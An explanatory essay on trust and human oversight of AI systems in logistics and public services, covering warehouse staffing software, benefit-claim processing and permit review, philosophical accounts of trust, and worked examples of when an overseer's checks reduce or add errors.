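# Trustworthy AI in logistics and public-facing services, and the part human oversight plays in trust

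## The systems, the people involved and the forms of human oversight

Logistics companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make, or help make, very large numbers of everyday decisions, such as which box a warehouse worker should take, which address a courier should drive to next, and whose benefit claim an official should look at again. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This wide definition covers both a forecasting model that customers never see and a chatbot that answers the phone. Ordinary rule-based programs often do the same jobs, and the difference matters little to someone who has lost a benefit. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the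 European Union's data protection supervisor, treats the two kinds of system together.

Most of these systems involve people who supervise them, carry out their instructions or are affected by the results. Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its outputs well enough to judge them, and change or stop what it does. Companies and governments often point to this oversight when they ask the public to accept a new system.

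### What the systems do

*Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) separates four of the decisions that software makes about a customer's order before anyone picks the products. The software chooses which stored stock will fill the order (item assignment), groups orders into batches, plots the picker's route through the aisles and schedules the work.

*Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) describes a worker who must pack an order into the best-fitting box, in the simplest case small, medium or large. It can be surprisingly hard to judge whether a set of objects will fit. A worker who mistakes a medium order for a small one fills the small box and needs another for the leftover products. A packing system can spare workers that judgement by telling them which box to use, but the best instruction depends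 on the mistakes people make. If a large box costs only slightly more, telling everyone to use the large one may work better than asking for the best fit.

Earlier in the supply chain, Amazon uses AI to forecast demand. In June 2025 it announced a model that makes daily predictions for hundreds of millions of products, using weather and holiday dates as well as past sales. The same announcement described Wellspring, a mapping system that combines satellite images, customer instructions and records of earlier deliveries to show drivers where to park and which entrance to use. Other last-mile systems change a driver's route as traffic changes. On delivery platforms, an app replaces the dispatcher, offering each job to a courier and often setting the pay. These choices also affect people who never see the software. Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent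 Transportation Systems and Logistics*, warn that delivery algorithms may unintentionally give poorer neighbourhoods worse service because roads and demand differ between areas.

Some newer systems act without human intervention. DHL Supply Chain, for example, uses software agents from the start-up HappyRobot to answer e-mails and phone calls and to book appointments, according to Dr. Web's *DHL setzt KI-Agenten in der globalen Logistik ein*. The target is for the agents to handle hundreds of thousands of e-mails and millions of minutes of speech a year.

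Public-facing services made up the largest group among 200 government uses of AI that the OECD reviewed, followed closely by internal operations. In an example of a social benefit claim from datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data site, the system extracts data from the claimant's documents, compares them with records held elsewhere and drafts a decision. An employee then checks the draft, decides and signs. Claims are difficult when, for example, income records contradict the income the claimant declared, or no documents show the claimant's hardship. The EDPS recommends that the system hand such cases to a person, and warns against assuming that it will do so unless someone has built in a way to do it.

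Tax offices make similar comparisons to choose which returns to examine. Debt-collection systems calculate overpayments and send out the demands, so a letter may be the first sign a person has that a system is involved. Chatbots answer questions about entitlements or missing parcels. Cities have also begun to use AI to check the drawings in building permit applications against local codes before a planner reviews them.

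### Who trusts whom

Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of a system, or of the organisation behind it, because they expect things to go well. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would make that trust deserved. Reliance means acting on a system's output, which people can do without trusting the system.

The overseer is the person whose job is to check, correct or stop the system, such as a shift manager or a caseworker. Overseers have to decide, often quickly, how far to trust a particular output. The affected person is someone the decision is about or who must work under it, such as a claimant, a customer or a courier. Many affected people never see the system, so they mostly trust or distrust the organisation that uses it. The deploying organisation has to trust the developer's figures and its own overseers' diligence. The developer counts on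 the organisation to use the product as intended. A regulator has to judge all of them, largely from records they supply.

These parties want different things, and the conflict is visible in a parcel depot. Amazon has been testing Full Facility Load Balancing, software that uses parcel volumes and forecasts to recalculate about every three minutes where a warehouse needs staff, and recommends moving people between areas. Amazon estimates that wide adoption would save $193 million in labour costs and nearly seven million working hours a year, according to *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, Dagens PS's Swedish account of Business Insider's reporting on internal documents.

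The company benefits when the whole building needs fewer hours, but a shift manager answers for one part of it. If the software recommends taking two people away after a brief dip in parcels, and the parcels return a few minutes later, the manager's area may fall behind while the building's figures hardly change. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reported in July 2026 that managers had complained of this, and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* found distrust particularly where a recommendation seemed to threaten a manager's own area. Workers have their own stake in these decisions. One manager objected that the software did not distinguish between a large, strong man and a slight woman of 67, for whom the wrong station could mean a punishing shift. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites and that managers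 still made the final staffing decisions.

The shift manager in this example both oversees the software and is affected by it. An override is a decision that departs from the software's recommendation. She may make one because she thinks the recommendation is wrong, or because she thinks it is right for the building but bad for her. The override data does not show which reason she had.

In a permit office, staff oversee the AI tool and applicants are affected by it. In March 2026, Denver's council approved a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck, which flags missing or faulty items in building plans so that applicants can correct them before submission. According to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026), the city receives close to 1,000 applications a month and accepts roughly 38% without issue, a share it hopes to raise to nearly 80%. The mayor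 has promised to complete every review within 180 days, with refunds of up to $10,000 in some cases where the city misses that deadline. Meanwhile, the planning department's budgeted positions have fallen from 310 to 251.

Applicants also want faster reviews. In Denver7's *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting*, Julia Richman says that in 2022 she waited seven months for anyone to look at her renovation plans, while the project's cost rose by 20% and she paid both rent and a mortgage. Richman now works for Clariti, which acquired CivCheck, so she also has an interest on the seller's side.

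Fewer incomplete files should mean less tedious work for planners. But the co-chief executive of Clariti, which sells the tool, told Sequeira in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that if it makes a mistake, it is up to the planner to vet the information properly. How much work this adds depends on the tool's accuracy, and the reported figures differ. A Denver official cited 99% alignment with reviewers' expectations in other cities. Seattle, one of the cities he named, measured 87% accuracy on completeness checks and 92% on design compliance in its pilot. These figures may not measure the same thing, but at 87% accuracy, about 130 of every thousand completeness checks would be wrong.

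Denver's council comes closest to being a regulator here. The one member who voted against the AI permit review contract doubted that current AI could handle complex codes, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026). Another member asked for the results to be checked after a year, since the money could have paid for staff instead.

### Forms of human oversight

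Writers on the subject classify oversight by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a decision. A human *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. The employee who signs the benefit decision and the Denver reviewer who makes the final check on a permit both have this role. *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand's AI Forum, uses the term in this strict sense.

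*Human Agency and Oversight*, a passage from the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, is worded more loosely. It requires only that a human in the loop be able to intervene in every decision cycle, even if they never do. The guidelines add that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, it would be impractical with a staffing plan that changes every three minutes.

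A human *on the loop* monitors a system as it acts and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who step in only when necessary. In the example from datos.gob.es, a bank's fraud system blocks suspicious payments automatically, and an analyst can reverse the block. This arrangement suits high volumes, but an error stands until someone notices it, whereas a benefit claim waits for a person's signature.

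People *in command* decide whether and how an organisation uses the system. An administration that uses AI to rank premises for inspection might leave the ranking to the software while its managers set the purpose, approve the rules, audit the results and suspend the system if it does harm. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, place this form at the top of a scale of human involvement. A person in command may never look at a single case but has the widest authority, including the authority to switch the system off. At the bottom of the scale, the human is *out of the loop* and does not intervene, as with software that regulates a building's heating.

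Review after a complaint differs from all of these because the affected person has to start it. Its value depends on contestability, the practical ability of that person to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Denver applicants can appeal when the city misses its 180-day deadline, which helps with delay, but someone who thinks the tool has wrongly flagged a sound drawing needs a reviewer willing to look at the drawing afresh. EDPS points out that individuals are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them, and they cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. It regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, since an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

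One system can have several of these forms of oversight at once, and the mix can change. Amazon's managers currently make the final decisions on staffing. The internal documents that HuffPost described include a goal of enforcing the software's decisions much more strictly in 2026, on the grounds that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy while it lacks control. Managers might then have far less power to refuse those decisions, even with the same title and screen.

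### Why a human check may not help

An overseer can rely on an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite other available information that should raise doubt, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when the system performs better than the person.

Demand for human oversight is nonetheless strong among both industry and the public. In its latest survey of logistics trends, DHL forecasts systems that reroute shipments and adjust transport capacity on their own, and calls for human oversight alongside them, as iAfrica's *DHL Puts Agentic AI and 'Compute Economy' at the Centre* reported in October 2026. But when the OECD asked whether government agencies using AI would keep human oversight and final authority in critical areas, 37% of respondents were confident and 36% were not.

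Yet EDPS is clear that putting a human in the process does not by itself improve decisions. An operator may have no real authority to depart from the output, may feel they know too little about a specialised subject to try, or may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right. According to datos.gob.es, the pressure to cut back human intervention grows as a system becomes more accurate, although the remaining 1% of errors may be numerous or have serious consequences. A caseworker who receives system-written drafts that are correct 99 times in 100 will end up agreeing with nearly all of them whether she reads them or not, so her signature does not show that she checked them. A claimant may therefore trust a decision because she signed it, even if she never reviewed it.

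## What it means to trust an AI system, and when trust is deserved

Research on trust in AI borrows most of its ideas from older work on trust between people. The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, for example, comes from a management article, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). The definition applies whether or not the truster could monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, and a claimant who needs a benefit to pay the rent has far more to lose than a customer waiting for a phone charger.

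### Trust between people

According to Mayer and colleagues, people deciding whether to trust someone judge that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, so an excellent technical analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity to a truster who doesn't share that principle.

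Some of these qualities can be present without the others. For example, a claimant may believe that a benefits office calculates payments correctly and applies its rules evenly, but still suspect that it would rather not pay her. The three judgements are only perceptions. People also differ in how readily they trust others before they know anything about them.

Some behaviour looks like trust but has other causes. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and that this predictability is why people don't bring him bad news. People also cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative or when someone else will punish a breach. A courier who accepts every job an app offers may do so only because she fears losing work if she refuses.

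In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from other forms of reliance, arguing that trusting people means relying on their goodwill rather than on their regular habits or their fear of punishment. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. By contrast, a friend who repeats a secret lets down the person who confided in her.

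People can keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. In one of Baier's examples, shoppers learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop, and they may keep buying there because they have no choice. Users of public services are often in that position. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, note that public authorities are the sole providers of their services and make binding decisions. An agency can therefore infer very little from a steady flow of applications about whether applicants trust it.

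Baier also observed that people trust others with particular things, and usually leave them some discretion in how to look after those things. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. A customer might likewise trust a delivery company with a parcel but not with a spare key.

Trust is not good in itself, since exploitation and conspiracy also depend on it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill said in a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example was the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She would rather people trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. In an interview with the Holberg Prize, *What ought we do?*, she called trustworthiness more important than trust, which she described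 as the response to it. By her standard, if customers trust a company more after it launches a chatbot, the company has achieved something only if both it and the chatbot deserve that trust.

### Trust in machines

Engineers faced these problems with autopilots and industrial controls well before the current wave of AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on such systems and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It treats reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

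*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap with newer systems. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, while others call AI untrustworthy but still change their moral judgements after hearing its advice.

Too much trust in automation and too little both do damage. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See call this kind of reliance on automation, where people should not rely on it, misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit, which is an example of disuse.

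To explain what people base their trust on, Lee and See adapted the three qualities from management research. Ability became *performance*, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became *process*, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence became *purpose*, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people use it as they intended. The last change is the largest because it attributes good intentions to the designers instead of the machine. It helps explain how a shift manager can accept that Amazon's staffing software forecasts parcel volumes well and still distrust its purpose.

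Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make these ideas precise enough to test. They argue that people always trust an AI system to meet a particular expectation, which the paper calls a contract. For example, a contract might be that the system will choose the right vehicle, or that it will not treat people differently because of their race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires some risk to her.

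The contract also depends on context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, even though its task looks the same.

One of their examples is a model that scores credit applicants and is right only half the time. If an explanation showed that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, a loan officer could trust it for the first group, even though its overall accuracy would be the same. She needs a way to anticipate which of its answers will be right.

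People can easily believe in a contract for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by changing how trustworthy the system is, at least in theory, and seeing whether the trust changes. A user who trusts a model because of its polished screen would keep trusting it if its predictions got worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good, although in that case it will do her no harm. Claimants' trust is also unwarranted if it rests on the signature of a caseworker who no longer reads the drafts. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly argues that believing in a contract does not by itself make trust appropriate, because the belief may be unrelated to what the system can do.

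Trust in an AI system can be warranted by the system's reasoning or by its record. The reasoning warrants trust if the user understands it and it matches what she already considers good reasoning, so even a simple decision tree will not reassure someone who has no idea how an expert would approach the problem. A good record can warrant trust in the same way that a long history of correct diagnoses gives patients reason to trust a doctor, but only for the kinds of cases it covers. For example, a test on ordinary parcels is not evidence of how well a system handles dangerous ones.

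### A dispatcher who trusts the system too much

Lee and See say that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The same degree of trust can therefore be reasonable for one kind of case and a mistake for another.

Suppose a parcel depot uses software to assign each shipment to a vehicle. Its recommendations are right 98% of the time for routine parcels, but only 70% of the time for hazardous goods, such as solvents that must not travel with certain other loads. The dispatcher trusts the software and follows 95% of its recommendations in both cases. If she cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, and so refuses at random, the results are as follows.

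| Per 1,000 recommendations | Routine parcels | Hazardous goods |
|---|---|---|
| Software is wrong | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong, and she follows it | 19 | 285 |
| Wrong, and she refuses it | 1 | 15 |
| Right, and she refuses it | 49 | 35 |

The dispatcher lets through 15 times as many mistakes on hazardous goods as on routine parcels. Getting better at spotting errors would help only to a limited extent, because she refuses just 50 of every 1,000 recommendations. Even if all 50 were real errors, 250 wrong assignments would still go out. Her trust is if anything slightly low for routine parcels, because even if she caught all 20 errors, her other 30 refusals would reject good recommendations.

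Lower trust in the software helps when it leads her to look at the load, consult the rules or ask a specialist. Following the software less often would not solve the problem by itself. If she followed a random 70% of its recommendations on hazardous goods, to match its accuracy, she would accept 210 wrong ones and reject 210 right ones.

Whether checking is worth the effort depends on the error rate and the cost of errors. Suppose a check costs €1 and catches any mistake, and each mistake costs €10. Checking 1,000 routine parcels would cost €1,000 and prevent €200 of losses, so the dispatcher is right to let most of them go. Checking 1,000 hazardous consignments would cost the same but prevent €3,000 of losses. Those checks would be worth making even if a mistake with solvents cost no more than putting a parcel on the wrong van, and a fire would cost far more. High trust is a fault with hazardous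 consignments because it stops her from making checks that are clearly worth making.

Her manager might never notice. If 50 of every 1,000 consignments are hazardous, the software is right on 966 of the 1,000, so a dispatcher who follows it 95% of the time looks sensible, perhaps even a little cautious. But 15 of its 34 errors are on the 50 hazardous consignments.

In Lee and See's terms, the dispatcher's trust has poor *resolution*, because it stays the same even when the software's capability differs greatly. It also lacks *functional specificity*, since she trusts the software as a whole instead of judging each of its functions. She may instead be following the software without trusting it, because the vans leave in ten minutes. The figures would look the same, but the depot would then need to give her more time, and telling her about the software's weaknesses would change little.

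*Trust in AI* (2022) builds on the idea of contracts. It recommends estimating separately how likely a model is to keep each contract, then combining those estimates with the risks and consequences to decide how much human involvement to retain. At the depot, the software could assign routine parcels on its own while a trained person decides on hazardous goods, provided that person has the time and knowledge to judge them.

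### Can people trust AI at all?

Some philosophers think that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake from the start. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sets out the case in detail, and *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine. Ryan's target is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it and the wider system in which they use it. He objects only to trust in the technology. His argument, which he limits to narrow AI built for specific tasks, runs roughly like this:

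1. People who trust someone have confidence in that person, think them competent and are vulnerable to what they do. People can stand in the same relation to an AI system.
2. They can also stand in that relation to a lift or a computer that they merely rely on, so trust must involve something more. The difference appears when things go wrong, because people feel disappointed by what they relied on and betrayed by those they trusted.
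3. Betrayal makes sense only where the other party could have acted out of goodwill, or had a commitment to the truster and was answerable for keeping it.
4. AI has no goodwill. Developers can program it to imitate an emotional reaction, but it feels nothing and cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.
5. AI cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does. The people who develop and use it can.
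6. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it, and nobody should call it trustworthy.

The argument depends heavily on the idea that trust must concern motives. The rational account in philosophy treats trust as only a well-founded prediction, so a dispatcher could trust software. Ryan answers with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him. Ryan thinks this shows that the account describes mere reliance.

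The example is convincing about employers but less convincing about software, because the staff worry that their employer might act on its hostility if the law changed, and a routing program has no suppressed hostility. But the company that sets the program's targets may well have motives that its couriers and customers should worry about.

People may trust AI systems even if philosophers think they shouldn't. Everett and colleagues cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They grant that trust in AI may be a conceptual mistake, but argue that researchers still have to study it because people treat AI systems as social agents and form impressions of their character from minimal cues. If Ryan is right, this is a reason for concern, because a chatbot's warm manner encourages customers to expect goodwill from something that has none.

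Ryan's point about responsibility matters more in practice. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that a company remains responsible for its product even when the product behaves in ways the designers did not foresee. A carmaker whose self-driving car caused a crash could not excuse itself by saying the car acted independently. Likewise, an agency that sends out a false debt demand should not be able to blame the algorithm.

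The usual reply is that people who say they trust an AI system are really trusting the organisation and the institutions behind it. Ryan largely accepts this. On eBay, he says, users rely on the website to process a sale and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Philosophers disagree about whether such trust is in the company itself or in the people who work there, but in both cases it is in someone who can make commitments and answer for them. A customer can rely on a delivery estimate and trust the company to put things right if the parcel disappears.

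The reply works well for customers and claimants, who deal with an organisation and seldom see its software, but much less well for overseers. The dispatcher may trust her employer completely but still has to decide what to do about the recommendation on her screen. To decide, she needs to know how well the software handles solvents, and it makes little practical difference whether we call her resulting attitude trust or justified reliance.

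According to the 2015 entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Mayer and colleagues' less strict definition allows trust in someone whom one could also monitor. On the stricter view, an office whose staff check every draft decision does not trust its software, though it may be right not to. But claimants cannot watch the checks, so they still have to trust the office to carry them out. Human oversight may reduce how much an organisation has to trust its software without reducing how much the public has to trust the organisation.

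### The official account and its critics

The expert group that Ryan criticises wrote the best-known official account of trustworthiness. In its 2019 guidelines, the group says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and breaks this down into seven requirements. The table lists them as summarised by Jacovi and colleagues, with an added benefits-office example for each.

| Requirement | What it covers | A question for a benefits office |
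|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, users' agency, human oversight | Can a caseworker change the draft decision? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | What happens to claims if the system fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, rules on access | Who can open a claimant's medical records? |
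| Transparency | Documentation, explanations, making clear that a system is not human | Do claimants know that they are writing to a chatbot? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, feedback from those concerned | Does the system flag some groups more often without good reason? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on individuals, society and democracy | Do eligible people stop applying? |
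| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, weighing of trade-offs, redress | How does someone get back money the office wrongly withheld? |

Human oversight is part of only one of the seven requirements. Even if a caseworker checks every draft carefully, that does not help a claimant whose medical records have leaked.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest treating each requirement as a source of contracts, so that people can check separately whether a system keeps each one. They also looked for standard documents that would provide the evidence, such as published summaries of a model's performance, but listed none for human oversight. This is understandable, because the quality of oversight depends largely on the organisation that uses the model, and the developer cannot document that in advance.

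Some requirements are also hard to define or to combine. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Bareis (2024) argues in *The trustification of AI* that ethical lists of this kind treat values as if they could be separated, which hides the tensions between them.

Another criticism, from the researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, is that the European Union (EU) has treated trustworthiness in law as though it meant acceptable risk. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts systems into four risk categories and requires either the provider or a third party to assess whether high-risk systems conform to its rules.

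A system whose risk is acceptable to a regulator may still not deserve the trust of everyone it affects, because the regulator looks at its effects as a whole. A regulator might accept a fraud detector that wrongly flags one claimant in a hundred because it saves public money and the office using it corrects most of its errors. If the detector wrongly flags one in ten claimants from a particular group, those claimants have good reason not to trust it, even if the regulator has approved it.

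Bareis adds that the EU's rules never define trust, which makes them slightly circular: AI counts as trustworthy because it has gone through the EU's procedure. In the EU's defence, a regulator can assess risks but cannot examine every person's reasons for trust, and a rigorous assessment is some evidence that a system works. The strength of that evidence depends on who carries out the assessment, and Bareis doubts that companies seeking profit will willingly hold themselves to demanding standards.

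Lahusen and colleagues argue that researchers can only understand the trustworthiness of AI in government by studying the applications together with the administrative practices that determine how officials use them and the regulations that permit and limit that use. Their example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The algorithm was biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes, and it violated privacy law. Correcting the bias would have solved only part of the problem, since officials also decide how to interpret a flag and what happens to the flagged family.

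The expert group's guidelines do call for all the actors and processes around a system to be trustworthy. Ryan notes this while criticising the guidelines for including the technology as well. But a list of requirements for AI systems naturally directs attention to the system. An office could publish excellent documentation and test its model thoroughly while giving caseworkers only four minutes per file.

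Official accounts also tend to treat distrust as an obstacle to the use of AI. Lahusen and colleagues instead write of "watchful trust", and Bareis argues that citizens who signal distrust can act as a healthy check by drawing attention to badly designed systems or empty promises. Jacovi and colleagues consider distrust desirable when a system cannot keep its contract. A person who knows where a system fails can still use it for the things it does well.

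For a public agency, then, complaints may fall because claimants have fewer mistakes to complain about or because they have stopped looking for them. To find out which, the agency would have to reopen a sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

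## What a human overseer needs in order to catch errors

A caseworker who signs draft decisions without reading them isn't really overseeing them. More time might help her, but only if she can also see the claimant's documents, change the draft and count on her office to act on the change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and set out what a person needs in order to do it reliably.

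### Four conditions

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. That is, she must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when it needs changing, control her own attention and actions, and want to do the job properly.

The amount of causal power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions committee member may only need to be free to disregard the software's recommendation and report the problem to its supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default.

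If Amazon's shift managers kept a button for refusing the staffing software's recommendations, but someone above them reversed every refusal, the button would be only a pseudo-option. A caseworker who can edit a draft still cannot prevent a claimant from missing rent if payments stop as soon as the software flags the claim and her review comes three weeks later.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. The shift manager knows things that may not be in the software's data, such as a worker's bad back. But she may have no idea why the software predicts fewer parcels in her area, and because it recalculates every three minutes, she has little time to find out.

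The caseworker has a different problem, because she may see only what the software extracted from the claimant's documents. If it misread a payslip, the rest of the draft may follow correctly from the wrong figure, and she will find the mistake only by looking at the payslip. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output.

Seeing the AI's draft first can also distort the overseer's judgement. People who see a high risk score before they read a file tend to notice the facts that fit it. An office could show her the draft only after she has reached her own view. That would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so the office might do this only for difficult claims and a random sample of the rest.

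Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion, alcohol and tedium can all take it away. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight will fail however conscientious the overseer is. The same can happen to a caseworker who reviews drafts that are nearly always right. The shift manager is more likely to have too much going on. Sterz and colleagues count hitting a stop button by reflex as a real decision, but deciding whether her area can spare two people takes thought.

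The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing an admissions system could override it to keep out applicants of colour. More often, the overseer's two roles conflict, as when the shift manager rejects a sound recommendation to protect her own area's figures.

Even a well-intentioned caseworker has an incentive to approve the software's draft if she has to write a report only when she overrides it. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who expects to explain her decisions may check more carefully, or may avoid overrides that she would find hard to justify. An office could reduce the incentive to approve by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

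Dull or hopeless work also weakens overseers' good intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's particular weaknesses or making sure borderline answers got a fair mark. The workshops explored what overseers want from their screens but did not test whether the preferred approaches catch more errors.

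Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. An overseer is effective when she has both this responsibility and fitting intentions. An overseer who lacks any of the three conditions therefore does not deserve blame for an error, although she may well be blamed anyway.

The four conditions are better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. "Sufficient" knowledge means enough to do the job, so whenever an overseer misses an error because she lacked information, we can say afterwards that her knowledge was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because they want the conditions to fit very different jobs. An office can still use them to avoid the wrong remedy, such as training a caseworker to spot errors when nobody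 carries out her corrections.

### The organisation around the overseer

An overseer can do little about most of these conditions alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore treat oversight as something an organisation has to build from human, technical and organisational factors. The human factors include the overseer's skills and motivation. The technical factors include the model's reliability, its warnings and how clearly the screen shows uncertainty. The organisational factors include time, resources and a clear division of responsibility.

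A failure in one of these can cancel out success in the others. The staffing software might show how uncertain its forecast is, and the shift manager might know how to read it, but neither will help much if her employer rewards her for accepting recommendations quickly.

Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, she needs access to the relevant clues, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In the benefits office, the misread payslip might be missing from her screen, in which case the office would need to fix the display. If the payslip were on page nine of a scan that she never opens, the office would need to add an alert. If she opened it but misunderstood it because she doesn't know how seasonal wages work, she would need training. To intervene, she needs the ability to act and an action that is feasible in the circumstances.

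Someone who looks at one case at a time will miss some errors. A caseworker could handle every file sensibly and never notice that the software refuses one group's claims more often than another's. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, people such as developers look at results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce the law and the organisation's contracts. People in different layers also have to communicate. If the caseworker cannot report the misread payslip to someone who can correct the software, she may have to fix the same mistake by hand for years.

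The researchers turned the framework into a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. Gaube and colleagues describe how using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, a deeper problem that the template cannot solve. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim from scratch for three years may struggle to recognise a bad assessment.

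### Oversight as signal detection

Even a capable overseer can do more harm than good if the software is usually right. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, helps explain why. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to detecting both inaccurate and unfair outputs. In oversight, the signal is a wrong decision. Overriding a wrong decision counts as a hit, and overriding a right decision counts as a false override.

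Suppose that software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. An overseer overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, and each override reverses the result. She corrects 12 errors and misses 8, but she also reverses 98 of the 980 right decisions. The total number of errors rises from 20 to 106, even though she is six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one.

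Oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

hit rate × error rate > false-override rate × (1 − error rate)

In this example the left side is 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.012, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098. To break even, she would have to reverse no more than 12 of the 980 right decisions, or about 1.2%. Even if she caught all 20 errors, her 98 false overrides would leave almost five times as many errors as the software makes on its own.

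She could instead override only when she is more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from her ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. The table keeps her ability the same and changes only the threshold. Its figures are rounded and use the textbook assumption that her level of suspicion follows one bell curve for right decisions and another of the same width for wrong ones.

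| When she overrides | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| When moderately suspicious | 12 | 98 | 106 |
| When strongly suspicious | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Only when almost certain | 1 | 1 | 20 |

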